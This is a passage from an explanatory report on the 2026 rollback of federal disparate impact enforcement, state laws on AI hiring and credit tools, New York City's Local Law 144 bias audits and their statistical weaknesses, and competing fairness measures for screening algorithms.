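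Credit regulation followed in April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the rule expressly eliminates the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, but the bureau had already told Congress that it no longer used the theory in supervision or enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

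Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in court on 29 October 2026. Theirs was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. A borrower could also ask a court to interpret the Act independently, since judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation. But the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A company that scores applicants for car loans therefore faces little risk under this statute for now, whereas a mortgage lender still faces disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

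In the summer, the administration also moved to end the yearly workforce reports in which tens of thousands of private employers give the EEOC demographic figures, as ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026) describes. These reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they can't be used to calculate a screener's selection rates, but they do show which firms employ unusually few members of a group. In August the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces credit discrimination law against many non-bank lenders, also stopped enforcing disparate impact, according to Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

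### The Justice Department's argument and the reply

The executive order changed how agencies act, while the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, is an attempt to change what the statute means.

The Office starts from the Constitution, which forbids the government to discriminate by race but does not guarantee equal outcomes. The government also may not push private companies into discrimination that it could not practise itself. Nearly every hiring procedure affects some group unequally, the Office argues, so employers who are liable for effects alone will protect themselves by considering race in their decisions. Its main example is New Haven's discarded exam. To avoid a conflict with the Constitution, the Office reads Title VII as a way to detect practices that probably disguise intentional discrimination. It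 relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act in a similar way.

On this reading, each of the three steps becomes harder for the applicant. She would have to plead and prove that the screener itself caused the disparity, not outside factors or the employer's other practices. The employer would only need to show that the screener rationally serves a valid business purpose. Any alternative she proposed would have to work equally well, including on cost, and she would lose if that was reasonably debatable.

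The Office also rejects the Guidelines' validation rules as far too burdensome, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study that correlates scores with job performance. It treats aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high-school diplomas as presumptively job-related, although the Supreme Court struck down Duke Power's diploma requirement in *Griggs*. The Office responds that the facts of *Griggs* suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination, even though the trial court did not find that the requirement was intended to discriminate.

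Civil rights advocates reply that the Office misdescribes the law. The National Women's Law Center's *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion* (2026) argues that Title VII has never punished statistical disparities alone, since an employer that can justify its practice wins unless there is a less harmful alternative. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises further objections that a group of former EEOC leaders made on 1 July. They point out that the 1964 text already covered practices that "tend to deprive" people of opportunities, that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing voting districts, and that the Office offers no evidence that employers respond to the doctrine by making race-based decisions. They also call the doctrine one of the few legal safeguards that make employers examine automated tools, and warn that the Office's reading would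 let employers use untested tools.

On the text of the statute the critics have the better case. Congress put the burden of demonstrating job-relatedness on the employer, and a presumption that tests are job-related removes most of that burden. There is a similar problem with the alternatives. The Office cites *Wards Cove* for the rule that they must be equally effective, counting cost, but the 1991 act tells courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before that decision. (The Court in *Wards Cove* was itself quoting a 1988 opinion, though only four justices had joined that part of it.)

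The Office's prediction about where the Supreme Court might go is better supported. The Court warned in 2015 that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions, and in *Ricci* it expressly left the constitutional issue open. After *Callais*, an employer will surely ask the Court to decide that issue.

### What the opinion binds, and what survives

Lawyers disagree slightly about the opinion's reach. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only the EEOC, which asked for it, while the National Women's Law Center thinks it affects every executive agency that enforces the relevant statutes. The disagreement matters little, because the executive order had already given the other agencies much the same instruction. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the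 opinion does not amend Title VII or bind any court. The Justice Department was therefore too confident when it announced that businesses could use aptitude tests and similar tools "without fear of violating Title VII" merely because their results differ between groups.

The three steps remain in the statute, and a rejected applicant can still bring a case under them, as one did against the software company Workday. But she no longer has a public investigator. The EEOC could demand, at no cost to her, the employer's applicant records, which are needed to calculate an impact ratio. Now she needs a lawyer willing to take the case and enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss before the employer has to hand over its data.

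The opinion does not cover age discrimination, because the Constitution treats age differently from race. The EEOC could in theory still bring a case over a screener that disadvantages older applicants. But its enforcement plan rules out all disparate impact lawsuits, so those applicants also have to sue for themselves.

Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion can complicate employers' decisions on whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops testing may lose a private lawsuit, while one that changes its tool after testing may face a claim that it acted because of race. It still seems most defensible to test before deployment and apply any change to all applicants, since the majority in *Ricci* allowed for this.

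The Uniform Guidelines are still formally in force, though probably not for long. The National Law Review points out that the EEOC's agenda states an intention but does not change the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October the agency had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. A proposal normally must still go through publication, public comment and a final vote, so the projected date of January 2027 looks optimistic. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, has already deleted the Guidelines from its own regulations, though it kept the requirement that hiring practices be job-related.

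Repealing the Guidelines would affect record-keeping most. Private employers would have much less reason under federal law to record how each of their tests affects different groups, so auditors may later have no such records to examine.

### Colorado's two laws

State law was the obvious replacement, and in 2024 Colorado passed the most ambitious law of this kind in the country. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", defined to include unlawful differences in treatment or impact. An organisation that followed the act's detailed duties was presumed to have used reasonable care unless the state attorney general proved otherwise.

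A deployer's main duty was to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and after any substantial modification. The assessment had to analyse the risk of discrimination, describe the steps taken to reduce it, and list the metrics used to evaluate the system. The act did not require selection rates or an outside auditor. But deployers also had to review each system every year to ensure that it was not causing discrimination, which seems difficult to do without comparing groups.

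The legislature first postponed the act from February to June 2026. In May 2026, before the act took effect, the legislature passed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027.

| Duty | 2024 act | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme | Yes | Dropped |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | Dropped |
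| Yearly review for discrimination | Yes | Dropped |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Dropped |
| Developer gives deployers documentation | Yes | Kept, in a simpler form |
| Notice that a system plays a part in a decision | Yes | Kept |
| Explanation after an unfavourable decision | Yes | Kept |
| Chance to correct data and ask for human review | Yes | Kept |
| Enforcement by the attorney general | Yes | Kept |

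Colorado dropped all the provisions that dealt with groups and kept the rights of individuals. From January, a rejected applicant in Denver should learn that an automated screener contributed to the decision, and she can ask a person to review it. She will not learn whether the screener rejects women more often than men, and the employer no longer has to find out. Colorado's general discrimination law still applies to the employer's decisions, so the result of the screening can be unlawful even though nobody had to measure it.

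### California, Illinois and New Jersey

Three other states rely mainly on bans. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. The law also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for such a group, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI in these decisions. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted a rule in December 2025 that sets out disparate impact liability under the state's discrimination law, in lending and housing as well as employment. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decision systems.

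None of these bans requires an employer to commission a bias audit. But they make it risky not to know what an audit would show, as Title VII did when it was actively enforced.

California goes further by giving employers an incentive to test. In a discrimination case under its employment regulations, a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recent and thorough the test was, its results, and how the employer responded. An old audit of a different version of the screener should therefore count for little, and an audit that revealed a problem nobody fixed could hurt the employer's case more than it helps. Employers must also keep the data from these systems for four years, while deployers in the EU have to keep logs for six months. California's retention rule may be the most useful provision in any of the three states for someone trying to verify bias after the fact.

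California's privacy rules add a second incentive. From January 2027, larger businesses that let software replace human judgement in important decisions must generally offer people a way to opt out. An employer need not offer an opt-out from a hiring tool that assesses applicants' ability to do the job, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rules do not specify how to prove that a tool meets these conditions, and a bias audit is the obvious evidence. The same businesses must carry out risk assessments, in which discrimination is one of the harms to consider, but they need not calculate selection rates.

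An older and much narrower Illinois law comes closest to imposing a duty to measure. An employer that relies solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to invite to an in-person interview must report the race and ethnicity of the applicants it invites, those it doesn't, and those it hires. A state department checks these figures for racial bias every year. An employer can avoid this reporting duty by having a recruiter watch some of the videos, and the law does not cover résumé screeners.

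### Federal attempts to override state law

Executive Order 14281 also told the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate impact liability. Title VII is an obstacle to such a finding because it expressly preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The government would have to show that a state's disparate impact rule forces employers to discriminate, which repeats the Office of Legal Counsel's argument.

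Lenders are already making a version of this argument. In September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If the association wins, lenders and employers in other states will probably bring similar cases.

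A separate campaign has targeted state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's 2024 act, which it claimed might force AI models to produce false results. In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit against the act by the AI company xAI. Colorado replaced the act a month later, before any court had ruled on it.

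An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Only Congress or a court can set one aside, and in the autumn of 2026 the proposals in Congress to override state AI laws were still bills. Their effect on discrimination rules would depend on their wording. A bill that overrides state laws about AI could block Colorado's SB 26-189 and the Illinois ban on discriminatory AI in hiring. It might not affect New Jersey's rule, because that rule applies to any neutral practice, whether software or a manager carries it out.

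## What does a New York City bias audit calculate, and what have the audits shown?

New York City prohibits employers from using some résumé screeners unless someone has calculated their impact ratios. Employers in Denver or Los Angeles can use the same screeners without this calculation. The City Council passed the New York requirement as Local Law 144 in November 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, settled the details in a rule in April 2023, after two earlier drafts and two public hearings, and began enforcement that July. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) collects the statute, the rule and the department's guidance for employers.

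### Which tools fall under the law

The statute applies to an "automated employment decision tool", which is software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a simple output about a person, such as a score, a label or a recommendation. The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in screening job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Under the rule, an output does this if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on something else, such as a recruiter's opinion.

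A résumé screener with a cut-off of 60 meets the condition if the recruiter never opens the applications that score lower. The same software falls outside the law if the recruiter reads all 200 applications and gives the score no more weight than experience. Only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give a score, and it does not have to defend its conclusion about whether the law applies before using the tool.

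The law has other limits. It covers only jobs tied to an office in the city. Software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply is exempt, because those people have not applied for a specific position. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool that rejects nearly everyone over fifty can still get excellent audit results. The rule takes its categories from the federal workforce report that the EEOC is moving to end, so the city may eventually have to write its own list.

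### What the employer has to do

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or the provider or have a financial interest in either. Auditors need no licence, and the department keeps no list of approved ones. A provider may arrange an audit and pass the results to its customers, but each employer remains responsible for making sure the tool has been audited.

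The employer must then publish a summary on the careers section of its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and impact ratios, and the date when the employer began using the tool. It does not have to state the job, the software version or the employer's cut-off, all of which a reader would need to know whether the audit describes the system now in use.

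Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available, but the rule does not require the employer to provide one.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more.

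Local Law 144 sets no passing score, so it allows an employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.30 to publish the figure and keep using the tool. The department warns in its guidance that discrimination laws still apply, but it refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. According to Wright and colleagues, the theory behind the law is that published results will let applicants make informed choices and give employers and providers a reason to use fairer tools.

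### The city's worked example

The rule shows auditors what to do with the example of a tool that screens résumés and schedules interviews. The provider has pooled applicants' records from several employers, and the auditor calculates the selection rates and impact ratios from them. The city's table for race and ethnicity, reordered here by selection rate, looks like this:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
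|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45% | 0.87 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

The ratio for Black applicants is 170/390 (43.6%) divided by 412/797 (51.7%), or 0.84, which meets the four-fifths rule.

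The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and then for each combination of sex and race, which can reveal a disparity that averages out in the simpler tables. In the city's example, the tool selects 42.0% of Black men and 52.2% of White men, a ratio of 0.81, while the ratio for Black women is 0.88.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 41 Native American applicants are 1.6% of the people in the table, so the auditor could omit their ratio from the published summary. The auditor would still have to justify the omission and report the group's size and selection rate, from which a reader could calculate the ratio. Among the combined groups, only Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, at 0.79, and the auditor could leave that out too.

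Leaving out the ratio for these 17 women is reasonable, since one more success among them would have raised it to 0.90. But a percentage is a poor way to identify groups that are too small to measure reliably. The rule's second example has 168 applicants, so a group of four men exceeds 2% and must be included. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people, which is large enough to measure. Wright and colleagues found that the reports they collected omitted 20% of impact ratios under the 2% rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

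The city's example also contains a mistake. The table above lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom 204 were selected, but the table of combined groups lists only 395, of whom 172 were selected. Thirteen extra applicants cannot account for 32 extra selections. With the smaller figures, the Hispanic ratio would be 0.84 instead of 0.97. Gerchick and colleagues found similar problems in some real audits, with tables in which a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

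### The applicants of unknown race or sex

The city notes below its tables that the calculation leaves out another 250 people whom the tool assessed but whose sex or race was unknown. The only thing the rule requires auditors to report about such people is their number.

Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much this omission could change a ratio. They take one group at a time and assume that everyone of unknown category belongs to it. The group's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all of those people and highest if it selected all of them:

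- lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)
- highest rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Dividing each by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the bounds on the impact ratio. For the Black applicants in the city's example, with the White selection rate held at 51.7%, the results are:

| Assumption about the 250 people | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
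|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the rule | 170/390 = 44% | 0.84 |
| All Black, all rejected | 170/640 = 27% | 0.51 |
| All Black, all selected | 420/640 = 66% | 1.27 |
| 38 Black, all rejected | 170/428 = 40% | 0.77 |
| 38 Black, all selected | 208/428 = 49% | 0.94 |

The true ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 0.51 to 1.27. If it were 1.27, Black applicants would have the highest selection rate, and the ratio for White applicants would be 0.79.

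Assuming that all 250 people are Black is unrealistic, so the last two rows assume that the unknown group has the same share of Black people as the known one, about 15%. This narrows the range to between 0.77 and 0.94, but the low end is still below four-fifths. If none of the selected people in the unknown group were Black, 22 rejected Black applicants in that group would be enough to bring the ratio below 0.8.

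Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, and several audits lacked it for far more people than they had it for. These were all the audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The audits came from 44 reports, and each covered one combination of tool and job. Where the number of applicants with missing data was available, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% if applicants with missing data resembled the others. Both percentages are of ratios that could have been below 0.8, so neither shows how many actually were.

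The department's guidance forbids auditors from inferring missing demographic data, such as by guessing a person's race from their name. This prevents one source of error, but the results then omit any applicant whose data is missing.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate of the unknown group, which the employer can easily calculate without knowing anyone's race. If the tool selected 125 of the 250 people in this group (an invented figure), at most 125 of them could be Black people whom it rejected, and the bounds would narrow from 0.51–1.27 to 0.64–1.11. This is still a wide range, but the public would know more than it does now, without any loss of privacy.

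### Scores above the median

This calculation works for tools that select people or sort them into classes. Many tools only give a score, and the employer decides how to use it. For these, the rule replaces the selection rate with a **scoring rate**, the share of a group's members who score above the sample's median. The impact ratio is then a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

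The city's rule gives a hypothetical example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Of the 28 Hispanic applicants, 64% score above the median, compared with 37.5% of the 40 White applicants, for a ratio of 0.58. The ratio for Asian women is 0.33. The city presents this example as a model of how to comply. An employer with these results could publish them and lawfully keep using the tool, unless another law prohibited it.

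The median is convenient because every set of scores has one and because it lets an auditor compare employers that use different cut-offs. But an employer with 200 applicants and a handful of vacancies will interview fewer than 100 of them, so the rate at which a group scores above the median may differ from the rate at which it gets interviews.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The scoring rate is 50% for both groups, so the audit reports an impact ratio of 1.00. But the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, 16 men and 4 women. The real selection rates are 16% and 4%, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

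A screening tool could easily favor men in a way the audit doesn't detect. If it gives a large bonus for a rare credential that more men than women have, a few men will move from the upper half of the scores to the very top. The bonus changes who gets an interview but not who scores above the median, so the audit's figures stay the same.

Using the median can also overstate the disparity in an employer's decisions. An employer that uses the scores only to remove the bottom few applicants might have a scoring-rate ratio of 0.70 and still reject hardly anyone. Gerchick and colleagues call the sample median an unrealistic choice and want auditors to report disparities at every point in the distribution of scores, along with the thresholds that employers use. The ratio at its own cut-off would be the most useful to an employer, which already has the records to calculate it.

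### Whose applicants the auditor tests

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use on applicants or employees. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' data. One that already uses it can rely on data pooled from several employers if it contributes its own.

The rule sets no minimum for how much data an employer must contribute to a pooled audit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool selects half of the 30,000 men and half of the 30,000 women in a pool, and that one employer contributed 150 of the women. If that employer's version of the tool had rejected all 150, and selection elsewhere had stayed the same, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's would have fallen only from 1.00 to 0.995. The employer could publish 0.995 as its audit result. The guidance also does not require the employers in a pool to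 use the tool for the same type of job, which creates further statistical problems.

Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. They also found sets of identical figures in reports that different employers posted. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the provider HireVue probably drew on the same underlying analyses. This may be lawful, since the rule permits pooling employers' data, but it means that several published audits can amount to a single piece of evidence.

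If there are too few historical records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not defined "statistically significant" and sets no requirements for the quality of test data. The summary only has to explain why the auditor used test data and where they came from. The guidance also lists test data as an option for employers that do not collect applicants' race and sex, so an employer can avoid an audit of its real results by not collecting that information.

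Of the 44 reports, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify which type the remaining 9% used. Some auditors used a random number function to generate scores for fake applicants. When scores are random, about half of every group will score above the median, so in a large sample the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. In another case, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group. Neither kind of test data provides evidence about the tool's effect on real applicants.

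### What the published results look like

Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the 116 audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. When the researchers treated each type of breakdown as a separate set of results, 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those sets, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the White rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

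Wright and colleagues seem to report something quite different, with only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in the 13 distinct reports they collected in 2023. Part of the difference comes from what each team counted. A full audit has 23 ratios, three of which are 1 by definition. If each of the other 20 independently had a one-in-forty chance of being below 0.8, about 40% of audits would contain at least one such ratio. Low ratios can therefore be rare and still appear in many audits. The later study also covered more tools over a longer period.

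Neither figure is a reliable estimate for hiring tools in general, because employers choose what to publish. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that, before their study began, removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they could not establish why. In a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many tools, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. A lawyer might well advise this, because a low ratio gives a plaintiff evidence, while the fine for withholding it is small and unlikely. Employers have one less reason to hide a low ratio now that the EEOC has withdrawn from disparate impact, but applicants can still sue.

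Auditors also did not all calculate the published ratios in the same way. Under the rule, no impact ratio can exceed 1, because each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate. Yet 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In the "culture fit" example, the Black scoring rate is 50%. Dividing it by the Hispanic rate, as the rule requires, gives 0.78, while dividing it by the White rate would give 1.33.

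Audits are also hard to compare from one year to the next. Gerchick and colleagues looked for 2024 successors to 25 reports from 2023 and found only 13, some of which appeared to reuse data from the same period as the year before. Employers often replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. Without a version number for the software, the researchers could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the software was different or because the applicants were. They could not identify the job in 62% of audits. In 86%, they could not identify the date when the employer began using the tool, although the rule requires that date.

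Some companies still made confident claims about their results. One provider's dashboard marked every result green based on test data alone. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even though race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The law sets no passing score, so each auditor decides what counts as a pass.

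### Why a missing audit proves little

Most employers have published no bias audit. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits as a job applicant might. The researchers listed employers that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships, added those already known to have published audits, and took a random sample of 391. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The team then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether it had missed anything.

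The search produced 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had a report, or about 5%. A year later, Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report claims that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software only stores applications, and an employer that doesn't score applicants has nothing to audit, so the difference between the two percentages doesn't show how many companies are breaking the law.

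Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance": an outsider sees no audit and cannot tell whether there should be one. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. Under the rule, these have different legal consequences:

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
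| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but has decided not to publish it | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends notices to applicants by email or post | Not for the missing notice, but the audit must still be online |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Probably, since the summary must be "clear and conspicuous" |

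Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may all have been right, but nobody outside the companies could check. One employer said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reports that some employers had given up the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. An employer may therefore have no audit because the law led it to stop using the tools, and a researcher who counted it as a violator would mistake a response to the law for a violation.

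The study has limits. Employers that recruit at Cornell mostly offer professional jobs, and practice may differ in shops and warehouses. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that arrive by email, and they searched only a few months after enforcement began. But the study's main conclusion does not depend on the exact percentages. Nobody can calculate a rate of non-compliance from public websites as long as the duty to publish depends on how much weight a recruiter gives a score. Wright and colleagues would instead require an audit of any tool that ranks or scores applicants, however the employer describes its use.

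### What the city checked

The department could find out more than a student searching the web, but it made little effort to do so in the first two years. In June 2025, its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). According to the testimony, the department had not received a significant number of complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

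In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff tested how complaints reached the department by calling 311, the city's line for questions and complaints. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls about hiring tools were misdirected and never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

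A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply. It would be weak even if the telephone line worked perfectly, because rejected applicants usually can't tell whether software scored their applications, let alone whether the law required an audit.

The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. According to DLA Piper, when the department decided whether companies had complied, it did not use the workbook it had written for such reviews or ask for the help available from the city's technology office.

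The 17 findings are only potential violations, and a single company may account for more than one. However, the department took the 32 names from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits, so these companies had at least tried to comply. The comparison shows that the department's reviews missed problems in public documents, but not how many other employers use a covered tool without publishing anything.

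The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt list its commitments, which include clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, consultation with the technology office, and monitoring of whether employers renew their audits each year. The department also agreed to use interviews and tool demonstrations, which could show how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

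The department refused to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the state had identified. These refusals undermine much of the rest, because better handling of complaints will not help when nobody knows enough about an employer to complain. Wright and colleagues had understood the law to give the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it.

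### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city has given the department more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* describes Levine's AI strategy as enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies.

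The new division could make a practical difference, since checking a bias audit properly requires someone who can recalculate the ratios and ask for the underlying records. But it must divide its attention between hiring tools, personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The proposed rules that WilmerHale lists concern hidden fees and AI chatbots, not the median or the treatment of missing data. The council has also ordered a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, under City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026).

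## Which measure of fairness should an audit use?

New York City tells auditors to compare selection rates, while the EU's AI Act lets the provider choose the measure. The choice matters because the same screening tool can look fair by one sensible measure and unfair by another. Most of the debate concerns four measures, each meant to detect a different kind of unfairness.

### Four complaints

Suppose a résumé screener advances or rejects each applicant, and an applicant is "qualified" if they would do the job well. In the formulas below, P(advanced | women) is the share of women the screener advances.

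The simplest complaint is that the screener advances too few women. The matching measure is **demographic parity**, which requires equal selection rates:

P(advanced | women) = P(advanced | men)

The impact ratio and the demographic parity gap both measure how far a tool departs from selecting men and women at equal rates. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, make two objections to using equal selection rates as the test of fairness. A tool can meet the test by advancing qualified men and unqualified women at the same rate, which can happen by accident if its training data included few women. And if a smaller share of female applicants than male applicants are qualified, even a tool that makes no mistakes will fail the test.

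A qualified woman whom the screener rejected may complain that it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. **Equal error rates** address this complaint:

P(rejected | qualified, women) = P(rejected | qualified, men)

P(advanced | unqualified, women) = P(advanced | unqualified, men)

The first line compares false negative rates and the second compares false positive rates. Hardt and colleagues call the pair "equalized odds" and use "equal opportunity" for a weaker version that keeps only the first line. False negatives harm job applicants. In tools that look for something bad, such as the model Amsterdam tested to flag welfare applications for investigation, false positives do the harm.

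Recruiters may have a different complaint, that a recommendation means less for one group than for another. **Equal predictive value**, also known as predictive parity, compares the share of recommended applicants who are in fact qualified:

P(qualified | advanced, women) = P(qualified | advanced, men)

If 70% of the men a tool recommends prove suitable but only 50% of the women do, a recruiter has a reason to trust its recommendations of women less. Calibration is a related but stricter measure that makes the same comparison at every score. Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can still have unequal predictive values above a particular cut-off, because one group's scores may cluster just above it.

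Finally, a rejected woman may care less about averages than about her own case, and complain that the screener would have advanced her if she were a man. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this complaint into a definition. A tool has **counterfactual fairness** if, for every applicant like her:

P(advanced if a woman | her actual record and sex) = P(advanced if a man | her actual record and sex)

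Changing "female" to "male" on a woman's job application does not show what score she would have received as a man, because she might have had a different career, perhaps without a gap for maternity leave. The auditor needs a causal model, a set of equations for how sex affects each item on a résumé. The auditor uses her record to estimate the traits that are independent of sex in the model, changes her sex in the equations, and calculates the résumé and score she would have had.

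Kusner and colleagues illustrate the idea with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone, without accounting for race, will unfairly overcharge members of that race. In a simple linear version of the example, the insurer can fix this by adding race to the model, which then separates the two reasons for buying a red car.

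An older definition, from *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), does not use causal models. It requires a tool to give similar results to similar people. Someone then has to decide how to measure similarity for the job in question, which can be as contentious as deciding whom to hire.

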